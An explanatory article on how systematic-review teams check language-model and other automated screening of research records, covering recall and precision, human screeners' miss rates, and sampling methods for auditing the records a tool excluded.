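# Human Oversight of AI-Assisted Research Screening: How Much Checking a Systematic Review Needs

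## How research screening works and how it is judged

A systematic review answers a question by finding and assessing all the relevant research, using openly stated methods that another team could repeat. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021), a widely used guideline on what such reviews should report, defines a systematic review by its clearly formulated question and its "explicit, systematic methods". Doctors and regulators rely on systematic reviews when they choose which drugs to prescribe or which vaccines to require, largely because a fixed procedure makes it harder to pick out the studies that suit a favoured conclusion.

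A medical review typically takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*, and the most time-consuming part is screening, which means deciding which of the thousands of documents found by a search meet the review's eligibility criteria.

### From search to full text

One review from July 2026, *Effects of exercise interventions on depressive symptoms in perimenopausal women in China*, followed the usual sequence. The team searched six databases and removed 1,912 duplicates, which left 4,628 records. A record is one search result, usually a paper's title and abstract. Two reviewers independently read all 4,628 against criteria fixed beforehand and excluded 4,571. The team then assessed the remaining 57 papers in full and included 19 studies. Reviewers call it dual screening when two people judge every record independently and settle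 their disagreements.

Cochrane, an international organisation that produces reviews of health research and sets standards for them, lists screening as the fifth of ten steps in a review in its training slides, *Selecting studies* (2022). Later steps include collecting data, assessing the studies for bias, and analysing and interpreting the results, all of which use only the studies that pass screening.

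That order makes wrongly excluding a record much worse than wrongly keeping one. If a screener keeps an irrelevant record, somebody spends some time fetching the paper, sees that it tested the wrong treatment, and drops it. If a screener excludes a relevant record, reviewers don't look at it again, and nothing in the finished analysis shows that a study is missing. The Cochrane slides therefore tell reviewers to remove the obviously irrelevant records at the first pass but otherwise to "be inclusive".

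There are two partial exceptions. One study can produce several reports (a protocol, a conference abstract, a main paper), so losing one record does not always mean losing the study. After screening, many teams also check the reference lists of the included studies and search for newer papers that cite those studies, which can recover a missed study. But Cochrane's *Technical Supplement to Chapter 4* (2024) treats the search for citing papers only as an adjunct to other methods, because researchers may be more likely to cite studies with positive results, and recent studies have had little time to be cited. So the studies recovered this way may not be representative of those that screening missed.

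The obvious safeguard is for people to read every record twice. An experienced reviewer needs between 30 seconds and several minutes per record, and reviews in public health, education and social care regularly exceed 20,000 records, according to *Using text mining for study identification in systematic reviews* (O'Mara-Eves, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). A cost-effectiveness analysis cited in *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI* estimated that screening 5,000 records takes 83 to 125 hours per reviewer, at a cost of about £13,000 in 2013 prices. Human screeners also miss relevant records, so even reading everything twice does not guarantee that a review finds them all.

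### Recall, specificity, precision and prevalence

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are relevant. A tool keeps 95 of the relevant records and 990 of the irrelevant ones.

| | Tool keeps | Tool excludes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Irrelevant | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,085 | 8,915 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all records that are relevant (100 of 10,000, or 1%). Recall, which many authors call sensitivity, is the share of relevant records that the tool keeps (95 of 100, or 95%). Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that it excludes (8,910 of 9,900, or 90%). Precision is the share of kept records that are relevant (95 of 1,085, or about 9%).

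A precision of 9% would be very poor for most uses of text classification, but it is tolerable in screening. People would have to read 1,085 records to find the 95 relevant ones, which would take about 18 hours at a minute each, compared with 167 hours for all 10,000. Precision also depends heavily on prevalence. If 1,000 of the 10,000 records were relevant, the same tool would keep 950 of them plus 900 irrelevant ones, for a precision of 51%.

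Overall accuracy is misleading here, because a tool that excluded every record would be right 99% of the time and would find no relevant studies. The share of exclusions that are correct, 99.9% in the example, is also unimpressive, since 99% of the records were irrelevant to begin with. As O'Mara-Eves and colleagues point out, people who use text mining in other fields usually care most about precision and accuracy, whereas reviewers put recall first.

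Calculating recall, however, requires knowing how many relevant records are in the excluded pile, and a team that uses a tool to avoid reading that pile does not know. Recall can be calculated in the example only because the example assumes the figure of 100.

In evaluations, researchers get round this by scoring the tool against a reference standard, a set of decisions that they treat as correct. These are usually the decisions of human reviewers, including their mistakes, and the choice of standard affects the score. If a tool dropped 10 of the 57 records that went to full text in the exercise review, but none of the 19 studies in the final review (one record for each), its recall would be 82% against the first list and 100% against the second. Both figures would be correct, so a reader who sees "100% recall" needs to know which list the researchers used.

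### Kinds of tool

Most screening software belongs to one of three types. The oldest uses a classifier, a program that researchers fit to past decisions to include or exclude records and then use to sort new records the same way. The classifier often produces a confidence score, but O'Mara-Eves and colleagues note that reviewers usually see only the final decision. How well the classifier works depends on whether the past decisions resemble the new ones.

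Ranking tools order records by likely relevance. Many use active learning, in which reviewers judge an initial batch, the software fits a model to those judgements and ranks the remaining records, and reviewers judge the records it puts forward. The software then refits the model, and the cycle repeats until the team stops. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* compared two commonly used ranking tools, Rayyan and EPPI-Reviewer, by measuring how many of the relevant studies screeners had found after reading 25%, 50% and 75% of the list.

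The newest family uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A team writes the eligibility criteria into a prompt, adds a title and abstract, and gets back a decision or a score. The team doesn't need a long list of past decisions to start, though a careful team still needs some to test the prompt. How the requests are set up also matters. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both 790 records from a Cochrane review of stem cell treatment for heart attacks, and varied how many records went into each request. Of these records, 93 were relevant, a prevalence of nearly 12%. The exercise review had a prevalence of only about 1%, so precision figures from a test set like this one would overstate the precision to expect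 in an ordinary search.

### The roles a tool can take

A review's protection against a tool's mistakes depends more on the job the team gives the tool than on the type of software. The table shows four such jobs applied to the 10,000 records above.

| Role of the tool | What people read at the title-and-abstract stage | What becomes of the 5 relevant records that the tool misjudged |
|---|---|---|
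| Ranking records | All 10,000 in ranked order, or fewer if they stop early | People reach them late, or never if they stop first |
| Second screener | One person reads all 10,000; people also settle disagreements with the tool | They survive if the first person keeps them and the disagreement goes the right way |
| Sole excluder | The 1,085 that the tool kept | Lost |
| Sole screener | None | Lost; the 990 irrelevant records go on to full text |

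One program can do more than one of these jobs. *Incentives for climate mitigation in the land use sector*, a review of schemes that pay people for environmental services, used EPPI-Reviewer to rank its records but still had two people screen all of them independently. It then retrospectively tested two arrangements that require less work. In one, a single person screened the ranked list and marked unclear records for a colleague. In the other, a single person screened while a classifier automatically excluded the records least likely to be relevant. Testing a tool this way is sensible because the full double screening supplies a reference standard and the review runs no extra risk, although it doesn't save any reading.

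O'Mara-Eves and colleagues reviewed 44 evaluations and judged ranking safe for use in live reviews, a tool as second screener acceptable with caution, and automatic exclusion promising but not fully proven. Most of the evaluations suggested workload savings of 30% to 70%, sometimes with a loss of 5% of the relevant studies, and there was almost no replication among them. The evaluations predate large language models, and their savings figures are now of historical interest. The ordering of the three uses remains more relevant, because it follows how much human reading could catch a tool's mistake before it reaches the finished review.

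Using a model as the sole excluder needs the closest look because it is easy to mistake for full human oversight. *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5, an early language model, to find trials of cancer treatments that involved genetic or molecular markers. The model kept 274 of 1,800 articles, and people checked those but not the 1,526 it excluded. To test the method, the team read a random sample of 300 articles. The model had kept 23 of the 25 relevant articles in the sample, along with 28 irrelevant ones.

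The human check removed all 28, so precision went from 45% to 100%. Recall was 92% before the check and 92% after it, because both missed articles were in the pile that nobody had opened. Chen and colleagues lead with a combined score, F1, that averages precision and recall, and it rose from 0.61 to 0.96. The whole of that gain is precision. A stronger model would miss fewer articles, but checking only its inclusions would still not bring any of the missed ones back. (With 25 relevant articles in the sample, the 92% is itself loose: the true recall could plausibly lie anywhere from about 74% to 99%.)

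### Verification and validation

"Checking the tool" can mean different things. In verification, people check the tool's outputs before using them. In validation within the review, they measure its performance on some of the review's own records and then rely on it for the rest.

The distinction between verification and validation comes from RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), a set of guidance papers whose definitions Cochrane has reproduced. Verification typically requires a person to read the entire output and amend it where necessary. Validation requires an explicit evaluation within the review, with a result that the team can defend as adequate, for instance performance comparable to that of human screeners. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, put the drafting of text under verification and any use of AI in screening under validation.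 That seems right, because a person can check a drafted paragraph by reading all of it, but reading all 10,000 records would amount to screening them by hand.

A team may verify some decisions and rely on testing for others. Chen and colleagues verified the model's inclusions, and any confidence in its exclusions had to come from testing. So when authors write that people verified the output, they may mean all 10,000 decisions or only the 1,085 that were easy to check.

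Teams that re-check excluded records can choose them in two ways. In a random-sample check, every excluded record has the same chance of being drawn, so the team can use the errors in the sample to estimate how many are in the whole pile and calculate a margin of error. In a convenience check, the team re-reads records that are easy to pick or look suspicious, such as those with a promising word in the title. This may find more mistakes than a random sample of the same size. A team that finds three errors among 50 suspicious records can correct those three, but it cannot estimate how many remain.

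Page and colleagues ask review authors to report how many people screened each record, whether they worked independently, and which automation tools they used. These details show readers how the screening was done, but they do not settle how much human reading is enough. In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng, writing as Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, acknowledges that the field has not agreed on how well a tool must perform or how confident its users must be.

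The remaining question is how much a review team can claim after a given amount of human reading. If two people have read all 10,000 records, the team can claim to have done as well as two careful people can. If people have read only the 1,085 records that a tool kept, the team can say that the studies it included belong in the review. Whether it can also say that it found nearly all the relevant studies depends on what it did about the other 8,915.

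## How many relevant studies human screeners miss

A widely quoted measure of human screening error comes from a randomised trial by Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*. The trial ran on Cochrane Crowd, a website where volunteers help sort search results for Cochrane reviews. According to its poster, *Single-reviewer abstract screening misses 13% of relevant studies*, 491 people volunteered and 280 of them, from 60 countries, qualified. Each did a training exercise, then received 100 abstracts on either a drug topic (159 people) or a public health topic (121 people).

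The volunteers made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, so about 12 people judged each one. The researchers scored the decisions against the two published systematic reviews that the abstracts came from. Numbers in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One screener | 86.6% (80.6% to 91.2%) | 79.2% (77.4% to 80.9%) |
| Two screeners | 97.5% (95.1% to 98.8%) | 68.7% (66.4% to 71.0%) |

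One screener therefore missed about 13% of the relevant studies, and a pair missed about 3%.

The study randomised which topic each volunteer got, but not whether they worked alone or in a pair, so the researchers presumably formed the pairs afterwards by combining decisions on the same abstract. The figures are consistent with a pair keeping a record if either member would keep it. If two people who each miss 13.4% of relevant studies made their mistakes independently, both would miss the same study 1.8% of the time. The pairs' measured miss rate of 2.5% is slightly higher, probably because some abstracts mislead almost everybody.

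In the earlier example of 10,000 records with 100 relevant ones, a single screener with these scores would miss 13 relevant records and send about 2,060 irrelevant ones to full text. A pair would miss two or three and send about 3,100. The second person saves roughly 11 studies, at the price of 10,000 more readings and 1,000 more papers to fetch. (Teams that settle disagreements before fetching anything would fetch fewer, but they could also talk themselves out of a relevant study.)

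### Why measured error rates differ

Other researchers have reported quite different figures for people screening alone. In *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI*, five teams of professional reviewers each had one member screen 2,172 abstracts on treatments for depression. For *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2024), three researchers re-screened 800 records from 23 Cochrane reviews. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared a review's lead author with a team of four trained students, who split the same 1,131 records between them. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and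 colleagues, 2019) collected four earlier evaluations covering 23 single screenings.

| Source | Who screened alone | What counted as relevant | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues | 280 volunteers | Decisions in two published reviews | 13% |
| *DistillerAI* study | Five professional reviewers | Trials included in a published review | 22% on average (11% to 35%) |
| Sanghera and colleagues | Three researchers | Studies included in the Cochrane reviews | 22.5% to 28% |
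| Figalová and colleagues | Lead author; student team | Papers judged eligible at full text | 17%; 18% |
| Waffenschmidt and colleagues | Nine reviewers | Mostly the consensus of two screeners | Median 5% (0% to 58%) |

The topic explains some of the spread, and the trial's randomisation does help here because it assigned topics at random. *The accuracy of single- versus dual-reviewer abstract screening* (Gartlehner and Affengruber, 2020), an earlier conference report on the trial with slightly different totals, found that single screeners missed 16% of relevant studies on the public health topic and 9% on the drug topic. Only randomised trials were eligible for the drug topic, while the public health topic also allowed other designs. The gaze review that Figalová and colleagues worked on was even harder to screen, since a paper could use eye tracking throughout without addressing what a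 look means to another person.

*Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* supports the same explanation. One or other of two reviewers had excluded 56 of the 325 eligible records, so a reviewer working alone would have missed 8.6% on average. None of the 56 were excluded for being a case report, a review article or a study of an ineligible age group, which a reader can usually determine from a fact in the abstract.

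The stricter groups of screeners missed more relevant studies. The trial's volunteers kept about 21% of the irrelevant abstracts, the professionals in the *DistillerAI* study kept about 6%, and the three researchers who re-screened the Cochrane records kept about 4%. Some apparent carelessness is therefore a choice about how much doubt justifies keeping a record, and readers can't see that choice from a miss rate reported without specificity.

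The evidence on training and experience is mixed. Waffenschmidt and colleagues found a median miss rate of 3% for experienced reviewers and 13% for less experienced ones, but the less experienced group had only three people, one of whom missed 11 of 19 studies in a single review. Gartlehner and Affengruber found no statistically significant effect of experience. Preparation for the particular review may matter more. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a 2026 review, Cochrane Crowd volunteers found 109 of 123 eligible studies (89%), and the review team blamed the misses on a complicated study population and a training module with only five practice records. In *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, the crowd wrongly rejected only 4 of 109 included studies.

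Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, found that 10.76% of single-reviewer decisions, in 25 reviews by one American centre, disagreed with the final list of included studies. This error rate is not a miss rate, because it counts wrong inclusions as well as wrong exclusions. Most of the errors must be wrong inclusions. The final lists held about 5.5% of all records, and at least one reviewer had to keep each of those, so wrong exclusions can make up at most about 2.7 points of the 10.76.

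### When the answer key is wrong

All these rates depend on the reference standard. Sanghera and colleagues credited the original Cochrane authors with 100% recall in every review because the authors' own lists defined which studies were relevant. If those authors overlooked a relevant study, it counts as irrelevant, and finding it lowers a tool's measured precision.

Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond human gold standards*, measured how often human reviewers misclassify abstracts, though on a simpler task than eligibility screening. Two people had sorted 1,020 abstracts of rheumatology trials into those that tested a drug and those that did not, with a third person settling disagreements. In 88 cases, at least four language models gave the opposite answer. A fourth person re-read those 88 and changed 38 of them in the models' favour, which put the accuracy of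 the human standard at 96.3%. That figure is probably too high, because re-reading only the disputed abstracts could not catch mistakes that people and models shared. On the other hand, the fourth person could see the models' reasons, which may have swayed a few close calls towards the models.

A few such corrections can change a tool's score noticeably. The test set that Fagerberg and colleagues used for their batch-size experiment originally had 98 relevant records. Two trained reviewers rechecked the human labels that all ten runs of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had contradicted, and changed five records from relevant to irrelevant. A tool that kept the other 93 and dropped those five would have scored 95% recall on the old labels and 100% on the new ones.

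When a model and a researcher disagree about a study, sometimes neither is plainly wrong. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) sorted 108 disagreements between models and researchers by cause and attributed five to human error. Many others arose from different readings of what a term covers. One model excluded a study because it did not count Volvo Trucks as part of the software industry, whereas the researcher counted any company that develops software. This was scored as a model error, although the criteria did not settle the question.

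Studies that every screener misses are a worse problem, because comparing screeners cannot reveal them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that when two reviewers both exclude an abstract it "disappears from the process". The gaze review gives some idea of how many studies are lost this way. It used two human screenings and two model runs to select papers for full-text review, and 316 of those papers proved eligible. The lead author had kept 262 of the 316 and the student team 260. Together they had kept 310 (98.1%), and only the models had kept the other six.

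That 98.1% is optimistic, because nobody checked the 209 records that all four screenings rejected. A later model run kept 13 of them, and a second look found that two should have gone to full-text review. The overlap between the two human screenings gives a rough estimate of how many eligible papers both missed. The students kept 81% of the eligible papers that the lead kept. If they also caught 81% of those the lead missed, then the 48 they did catch imply that both missed about 11, not six. The true number would be higher if papers that one person misses tend to be hard for the next person too. The lead had also removed 4,160 records based on their titles alone, and the study did not test those decisions.

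### Screening a fifth of the records twice

Full dual screening takes a lot of work, and rapid reviews, which give up some rigour to deliver an answer sooner, have an accepted way to do less of it. Nussbaumer-Streit, Sommer and colleagues describe the method for Cochrane's Rapid Reviews Methods Group in *Rapid reviews methods series*. Two people screen the same portion of the records, for example 20%, then discuss their conflicts and work out how often they agreed. If they agreed on at least 80%, one person screens each remaining record. Otherwise, both keep screening until agreement improves. The group advises against single screening from the start, and cites the 13% figure as a reason.

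In *Understanding the Mechanisms that Promote Desistance from Sexual Offending* (2026), the first author screened everything and an assistant re-screened about 20%, or 208 titles and abstracts. They agreed on 83.8% of exclusions and 82.4% of inclusions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.66.

With the trial's figures, screening a fifth of the records at 97.5% recall and the rest at 86.6% gives the shortcut about 89% recall overall, only two points better than one person working alone. The discussion might well raise that figure by making both people better screeners, and this is the best argument for the procedure. Two people who have argued over 200 abstracts have found the vague words in their criteria and agreed what they mean. Low agreement is also a sign that screeners may be missing studies. On the gaze review, the lead author and students agreed on only 72.8%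 of records, so the 80% rule would have kept them both reading, and each of them was missing more than a sixth of the eligible papers.

High agreement is much weaker evidence. Suppose two people screen 2,000 records, 20 of them relevant, and both wrongly exclude the same 10. If they agree on everything else, agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, yet they have missed half of the relevant records. When relevant records are scarce, most agreement is also on obvious rejects. Screeners in *A rapid review of the barriers and facilitators* agreed on 97.2% of titles and abstracts, but kappa was 0.742. Kappa corrects for easy agreement but not for shared mistakes. The sample may also hold too few relevant records for the team to estimate recall. A fifth of the 4,628 records in the exercise review would have contained about four of its 19 included studies.

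Critics sometimes overstate how many relevant studies a single screener misses. *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (2025) calculates that if two people screen half of 1,000 records with 90% agreement, 50 potentially eligible articles could be lost when one person screens the other half. Fifty is the number of disagreements to expect if two people screened that half as well. In some of those cases the single screener would have kept the record, and most of the rest would involve irrelevant papers. Critics are right that the agreement rate doesn't show how many eligible articles are lost, but 50 is the upper limit in this example.

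Agreement has the same weakness when a team uses it to approve a tool. The protocol for *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response* (2026) requires a language model to match two human reviewers on at least 98% of records in batches of 300. At the 1% prevalence of the earlier example, a model that excluded every record would meet that threshold.

### The benchmark for a tool

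Researchers currently hold tools to three different standards. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (2026) takes the trial's 86.6% as human performance and concludes that language models match it. Elicit, which sells a screening tool, compares its model's 97% recall and 93% specificity with 98% and 69% for two human reviewers. Those human figures match the trial's, so the model and the reviewers apparently screened different records. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (2025) argues that a model excluding records on its own needs perfect recall.

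Perfect recall is the wrong standard for a screening tool, because two careful people do not reach it and nobody could verify it against an answer key that contains mistakes. Matching one screener is a fair standard for a tool that replaces one of the two people in dual screening, as Wang and colleagues suggest, provided that the tool and the remaining person tend to miss different studies. It is also fair in a rapid review that would otherwise have used one person. But a tool that excludes records on its own in a full systematic review replaces both people, so it should match the pair, which on the trial's figures means a recall of about 97%.

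Even that number can't safely be applied to other reviews, because people working alone missed 9% of relevant studies on one of the trial's topics and 16% on the other. A tool with 90% recall might miss fewer studies than a person on the gaze papers but more on a simple drug question. A fair comparison has the tool and two people screen the same records, then rechecks every disagreement, including records that the tool kept but both people excluded.

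## How three reviews checked the records a tool excluded

Most teams let the tool exclude records and then check the exclusions in a way that takes less work than screening everything by hand. Oliveira, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Polyunsaturated Fatty Acid Supplementation in Multiple Sclerosis Management*, had a person re-read every record that a language model had excluded. Devane, Briel and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol for a core outcome set for pharmacological treatments in hospitalised patients*, planned to re-read only a sample of the excluded records. Lee and Song (2026), in *Operative Indications for Lateral Compression Type 1 Pelvic Ring Injuries*, checked every abstract that their model rejected, but only the rejected titles that contained certain words.

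### Reading every exclusion

Oliveira and colleagues had 2,151 records left after removing duplicates. They gave GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, their eligibility criteria and asked it to label each record Include, Uncertain or Exclude, with a short reason. They told it to use Uncertain when the title and abstract were not enough to decide. The model labelled 40 records Include, 15 Uncertain and 1,960 Exclude. The other 136 were probably further duplicates, which the model also had to flag. A reviewer then read all 1,960 exclusions and moved one (0.05%) to full-text assessment.

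That check takes 16 to 33 hours at 30 seconds to a minute per record. Two people screening all 2,151 records independently would need 4,302 readings, and this workflow needed about half as many, so the model roughly replaced the second screener. The workflow saved no reading compared with one person screening alone. The reviewer may still have worked faster, because confirming a stated reason for exclusion is quicker than thinking of one.

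In return, the team can claim that a person judged every record. In principle this could be as safe as dual screening, since the review loses a relevant study only if the model and the reviewer both reject it. But that depends on the reviewer being ready to overrule the model, and a single correction in 1,960 is poor evidence of such readiness. The result would be the same if the model were nearly faultless or the reviewer were inattentive. The team had no one independently re-screen a sample of the exclusions, reasoning that the reviewer had already checked them all. Lee and Song also relied at first on a complete check of their rejected abstracts, which missed six errors.

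### What a clean sample can rule out

Devane and colleagues wanted a list of the outcomes that drug trials report for adults in hospital with viral respiratory infections. Under their protocol, a classifier picks out the records that are probably randomised trials. A language model then labels each of these records as relevant, uncertain or irrelevant, and a person screens the uncertain ones. To audit the model, one reviewer independently screens 10% of the relevant group and 10% of the irrelevant group, up to 500 records from each.

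The audit can find missed trials only among the records labelled irrelevant. It can't find a trial that the classifier set aside at the start, because the sample comes only from records that the language model labelled. The protocol specifies random selection for human checks of extracted data, but not explicitly for this audit, and the calculation below holds only for a random sample.

Suppose a tool has excluded 8,000 records and a reviewer finds no relevant ones in a random sample of 500. If a share *p* of the excluded records were relevant, the probability of that result would be about (1 − *p*)^500. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%, or 48 of the 8,000 records, and is lower for any larger share. For a sample of *n* records, solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

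The team can therefore be 95% confident that the tool missed no more than about 48 relevant records. If people found 60 relevant records among those the tool kept, recall could be as low as 60 out of 108, or 56%. The tool may well have missed nothing, but a team that finds no errors in 500 exclusions has ruled out only a recall below 56%, whereas two careful people achieve 97%.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, give exact versions of this bound. One accounts for a reviewer never drawing the same record twice, which lowers the limit in the example from 48 to 46. They also prove that a team cannot get any useful bound without reading some excluded records, because checking every record the tool kept would give the same results whether none or all of the excluded records were relevant.

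A higher guarantee takes a lot of reading. In the example, a clean sample of 1,000 would show that recall is at least 73%, a sample of 2,000 at least 86%, and a sample of 4,000, which is half the pile, at least 94%.

The bound also depends on two assumptions that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari state. The first is that the reviewer recognises every relevant record in the sample. If the reviewer notices only 87% of them, as single screeners did in the Cochrane Crowd trial, the bound of 48 rises to about 55. The second is that the team fixed the tool's settings before it read the sample. A team that finds errors, rewrites its prompt and runs the model again needs a fresh sample, because it has fitted the new prompt to the old sample.

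### Why a fixed percentage is a poor rule

If a 10% sample of the exclusions contains no relevant records, the tool could still have wrongly excluded about 28, whether it excluded 1,000 records or 5,000. Each missed record has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 28 are left out is 0.9^28, or about 5%. Checking 10% of a larger set therefore takes more work without lowering this limit. Missing 28 records would be tolerable for a review that found 500 relevant records, since recall would be at least about 95%. For a review that found 20, recall could be 42%.

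The maximum of 500 makes the problem worse for large reviews. The table applies the protocol's rule to piles of different sizes, assuming that the review found 60 relevant records and that a random sample of the pile contained none.

| Records excluded | Records re-read | Missed records that the team can't rule out | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 28 | 68% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 28 | 68% |
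| 8,000 | 500 | 46 | 57% |
| 20,000 | 500 | 117 | 34% |

*Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia*, a small review, checked a 10% sample of the excluded records. Claude, Anthropic's language model, proposed excluding 663 of 687 records. Reviewers re-screened a random 66 of the 663 and agreed with the model every time, but up to 27 relevant records could still be among the other 597. The model had proposed only 24 records for inclusion or full-text reading, so even if all 24 were eligible, recall could have been as low as 47%. Reading the other 597 would have taken one person about ten hours.

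Devane and colleagues set no pass mark for their screening audit, but they set one for data extraction, which a model also helps with. People check 200 extracted items or 10% of them, whichever is greater, so the sample has a minimum size, whereas the screening sample has a maximum. The team accepts the extraction if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is no more than 8%. Otherwise it enlarges the sample. If the result is still too poor after three rounds, the team reworks the model, and if the final error rate is above 5%, it checks everything by hand.

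Those percentages would not work for screening, because an error rate of 5% among 8,000 exclusions would mean 400 missed trials. A sensible pass mark would limit the number of missed studies in proportion to the number found. Some missed trials may matter less in this project than in a review of whether a drug works, because the team wants the range of outcomes that trials report. Missing a trial does no harm if other trials reported the same outcomes.

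### When the sample contains a missed study

If one of the 500 sampled records were relevant, the tool would have missed an estimated 16 relevant records in all (1/500 of 8,000). The upper limit would rise from 48 to about 76, because the multiplier in the rule of three would go up from 3 to about 4.7. Estimated recall would fall from 100% to 79%, and recall could be as low as 44%. Adding the one record found in the sample to the review would still leave an estimated 15 relevant records missing.

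*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviewed language models that judge whether software has passed its tests. One of 207 sampled exclusions was wrong, which implied about nine missed records among the 1,860 exclusions that nobody had re-read, with a 95% range from 0 to about 50. About half of the papers the team read in full had proved eligible (54 of 114), so nine missed records would mean about four more studies. In the worst case, four more studies could turn one of the review's narrow majorities, 42 of 83 studies, into a minority.

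That is much more useful to a reader than a miss rate of 0.48% alone. But the team tested its conclusions against the middle of the range. At the upper limit of 50 missed records, the same conversion gives about 24 further studies.

The exclusion error rate alone can also make a review look worse than it is. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader re-screened 122 of 591 exclusions and found seven eligible papers, an error rate of nearly 6%. That was far higher than in any of the earlier examples, and it implied about 21 more eligible papers among the 469 unchecked exclusions. But the review already included 1,522 papers, so its estimated recall was 98.6%. It had excluded far fewer papers than it included, the reverse of what is usual in medical reviews.

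Review teams have responded differently to errors found in a sample. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Continuous glucose monitoring for diabetes prevention in adults with prediabetes*, let Claude Sonnet 5 exclude 339 of 436 search results without checking each decision. They later re-screened a random 100 of the 339 and found two wrong exclusions, an error rate of 2% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 7.0%). At that rate, the 239 unread records probably held about five more eligible studies, and at the interval's upper limit they might have held 17. The finished review included 48 studies. The two reviewers could have read the 239 records in about four hours each, but they left them unread and reported this as a limitation.

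Their audit also shows that errors can be hard to count. When the reviewers re-screened the sample, they rejected one of the two wrongly excluded papers, a dietary trial, and reversed that decision only on a further look. They first counted another paper as eligible and later decided it was not. With only two errors in the sample, changing one decision would raise or lower the estimated miss rate by half.

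*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of research on waste heat in cities, was much more cautious. Its model had given each rejection a confidence level, and the team randomly sampled 90 high-confidence and 60 medium-confidence rejections. None of the 90 was relevant. The audit flagged nine records for full-text reading, and none of those was relevant either. Strictly counted, that is zero errors in 150. The team still considered nine doubtful records too many, so it re-screened all the remaining medium-confidence rejections and recovered 12 papers for a collection of 580.

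### Known papers and suspicious titles

Lee and Song used two targeted checks on their rejected titles rather than a full check or a random sample. Their search returned 420 different records. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the titles first and proposed excluding 304, of which 297 stayed excluded on grounds of eligibility. The reviewer did not check these decisions individually, but confirmed that the model had kept every "sentinel" record, meaning a paper the team had chosen beforehand as one a sound process should retain. The reviewer also re-read 27 excluded titles that combined a term for lateral compression, the type of fracture under review, with a term for treatment or instability. The reviewer found no errors in either check.

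The 27 titles can't be used to set an upper limit on how many relevant records the model missed, because the team chose them by keyword and the other 270 had no chance of selection. Relevant papers don't always have the expected words in their titles. One study in the finished review, "Examination under anesthetic for occult pelvic ring instability", does not mention lateral compression in its title, so the keyword check would have missed it if the model had wrongly rejected it.

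Even 27 titles drawn at random would have been weak evidence that the exclusions were right. By the rule of three, up to 3/27 of the 297 exclusions, or 33 records, could have been relevant (about 30 by the exact method). The review included 31 reports at that point, so it could have been missing about half of the relevant ones.

Sentinel records have a similar weakness. The team knows at once that something is wrong if a tool rejects one, but learns much less if the tool keeps them all, because the papers reviewers already know about are often the prominent ones with clear titles. Even if a team could pick five sentinels at random from all the relevant papers, a tool with a recall of 55% would still keep all five one time in twenty.

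A targeted check finds errors faster than a random audit. Before its random audit, the waste-heat team ran its model a second time over 2,497 rejected records. The model marked 154 of them for another look, and 25 of those ended up in the review. The random audit then covered 150 records, and none proved relevant. The comparison slightly favors the targeted check, because it had already removed many of the errors before the audit began. A reviewer can also re-read 27 suspicious titles in a few minutes, and one wrong exclusion among them might reveal a badly worded criterion that has caused others.

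Targeted searches and random sampling work well together when the team keeps their results separate. The team can use keywords, the model's confidence levels or a second run to find and correct as many errors as possible, then draw a random sample from the remaining records to estimate how many errors the search missed. It can also sample doubtful records more heavily than obvious ones, as long as it draws at random within each group and weights the results by group size.

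### What a blinded sample found

The errors in the pelvic review occurred at the stage Lee and Song had checked most thoroughly. After title screening, the model read 116 abstracts and proposed excluding 77 of them, giving a reason and the supporting text for each. The reviewer checked all 77 and agreed with each exclusion. The team submitted its paper with 31 included reports.

During peer review in October 2026, a second surgeon independently screened a random sample of 20 titles and 10 abstracts from the excluded records. The team mixed in five records that had gone forward to full text, so the surgeon could not assume every record had been excluded. The surgeon would have kept all five, none of the 20 excluded titles, and two of the 10 excluded abstracts, whose papers both proved eligible.

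The original reviewer then re-screened the other 75 abstracts without seeing the model's proposals or the earlier decisions. Eight went on to full-text review, and four of those were eligible. The review grew from 31 reports to 37, so its original recall was at most 84%, slightly lower than the average single screener's in the Cochrane Crowd trial.

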